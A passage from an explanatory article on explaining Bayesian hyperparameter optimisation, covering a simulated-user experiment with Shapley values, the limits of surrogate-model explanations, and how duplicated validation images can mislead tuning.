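This team did better on average than the program alone, the simulated user alone, a team in which the user took over every second trial, and a team that compared the proposed settings directly without Shapley values. It came first for all 15 people, and the advantage was statistically significant for ten of them. But when the researchers drastically reduced the simulated user's starting knowledge, every team did worse than the program alone.

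The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that Shapley values can help users decide when to overrule the program if they already know much more than it does. No real person read an explanation or made a decision in the experiment. CISPA, the German research centre where Rodemann works, says user studies are the next step. The suit also had only two parameters to tune, and MCML (2025), a machine-learning centre in Munich, lists explaining searches with more parameters as an open challenge.

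Real experts might also use explanations to reject good surprises, such as the unexpected hyperparameter values that worked best for AlphaGo.

### Right about the surrogate, wrong about the network

Moosbauer and colleagues point out that an explanation of the surrogate supports conclusions about the real effects of hyperparameters only if the surrogate is accurate. An engineer can check the surrogate's accuracy by training networks with a few settings that the search avoided and comparing their errors with those the surrogate predicted.

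Even a perfect surrogate only relates settings to measured errors. It might show that accuracy is four percentage points higher with a learning rate of 0.02 than with 0.001, but not whether the higher rate helped the network find better features or just let it finish learning in the time available. To find out, the engineer would have to study the training runs. The surrogate also contains no information about what the tuned network computes from an image.

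The measured error may be the wrong target. Suppose a tenth of the validation images are accidental copies of training images. A network that memorises its training data gets all the copies right, so a very small weight decay can lower the validation error even if it makes the network worse on new images, and Bayesian optimisation would choose it. The partial dependence plot would correctly show the validation error falling as the weight decay shrinks, and the Shapley values would correctly attribute the choice to the weight decay. Someone would have to look at the validation images to discover the problem.
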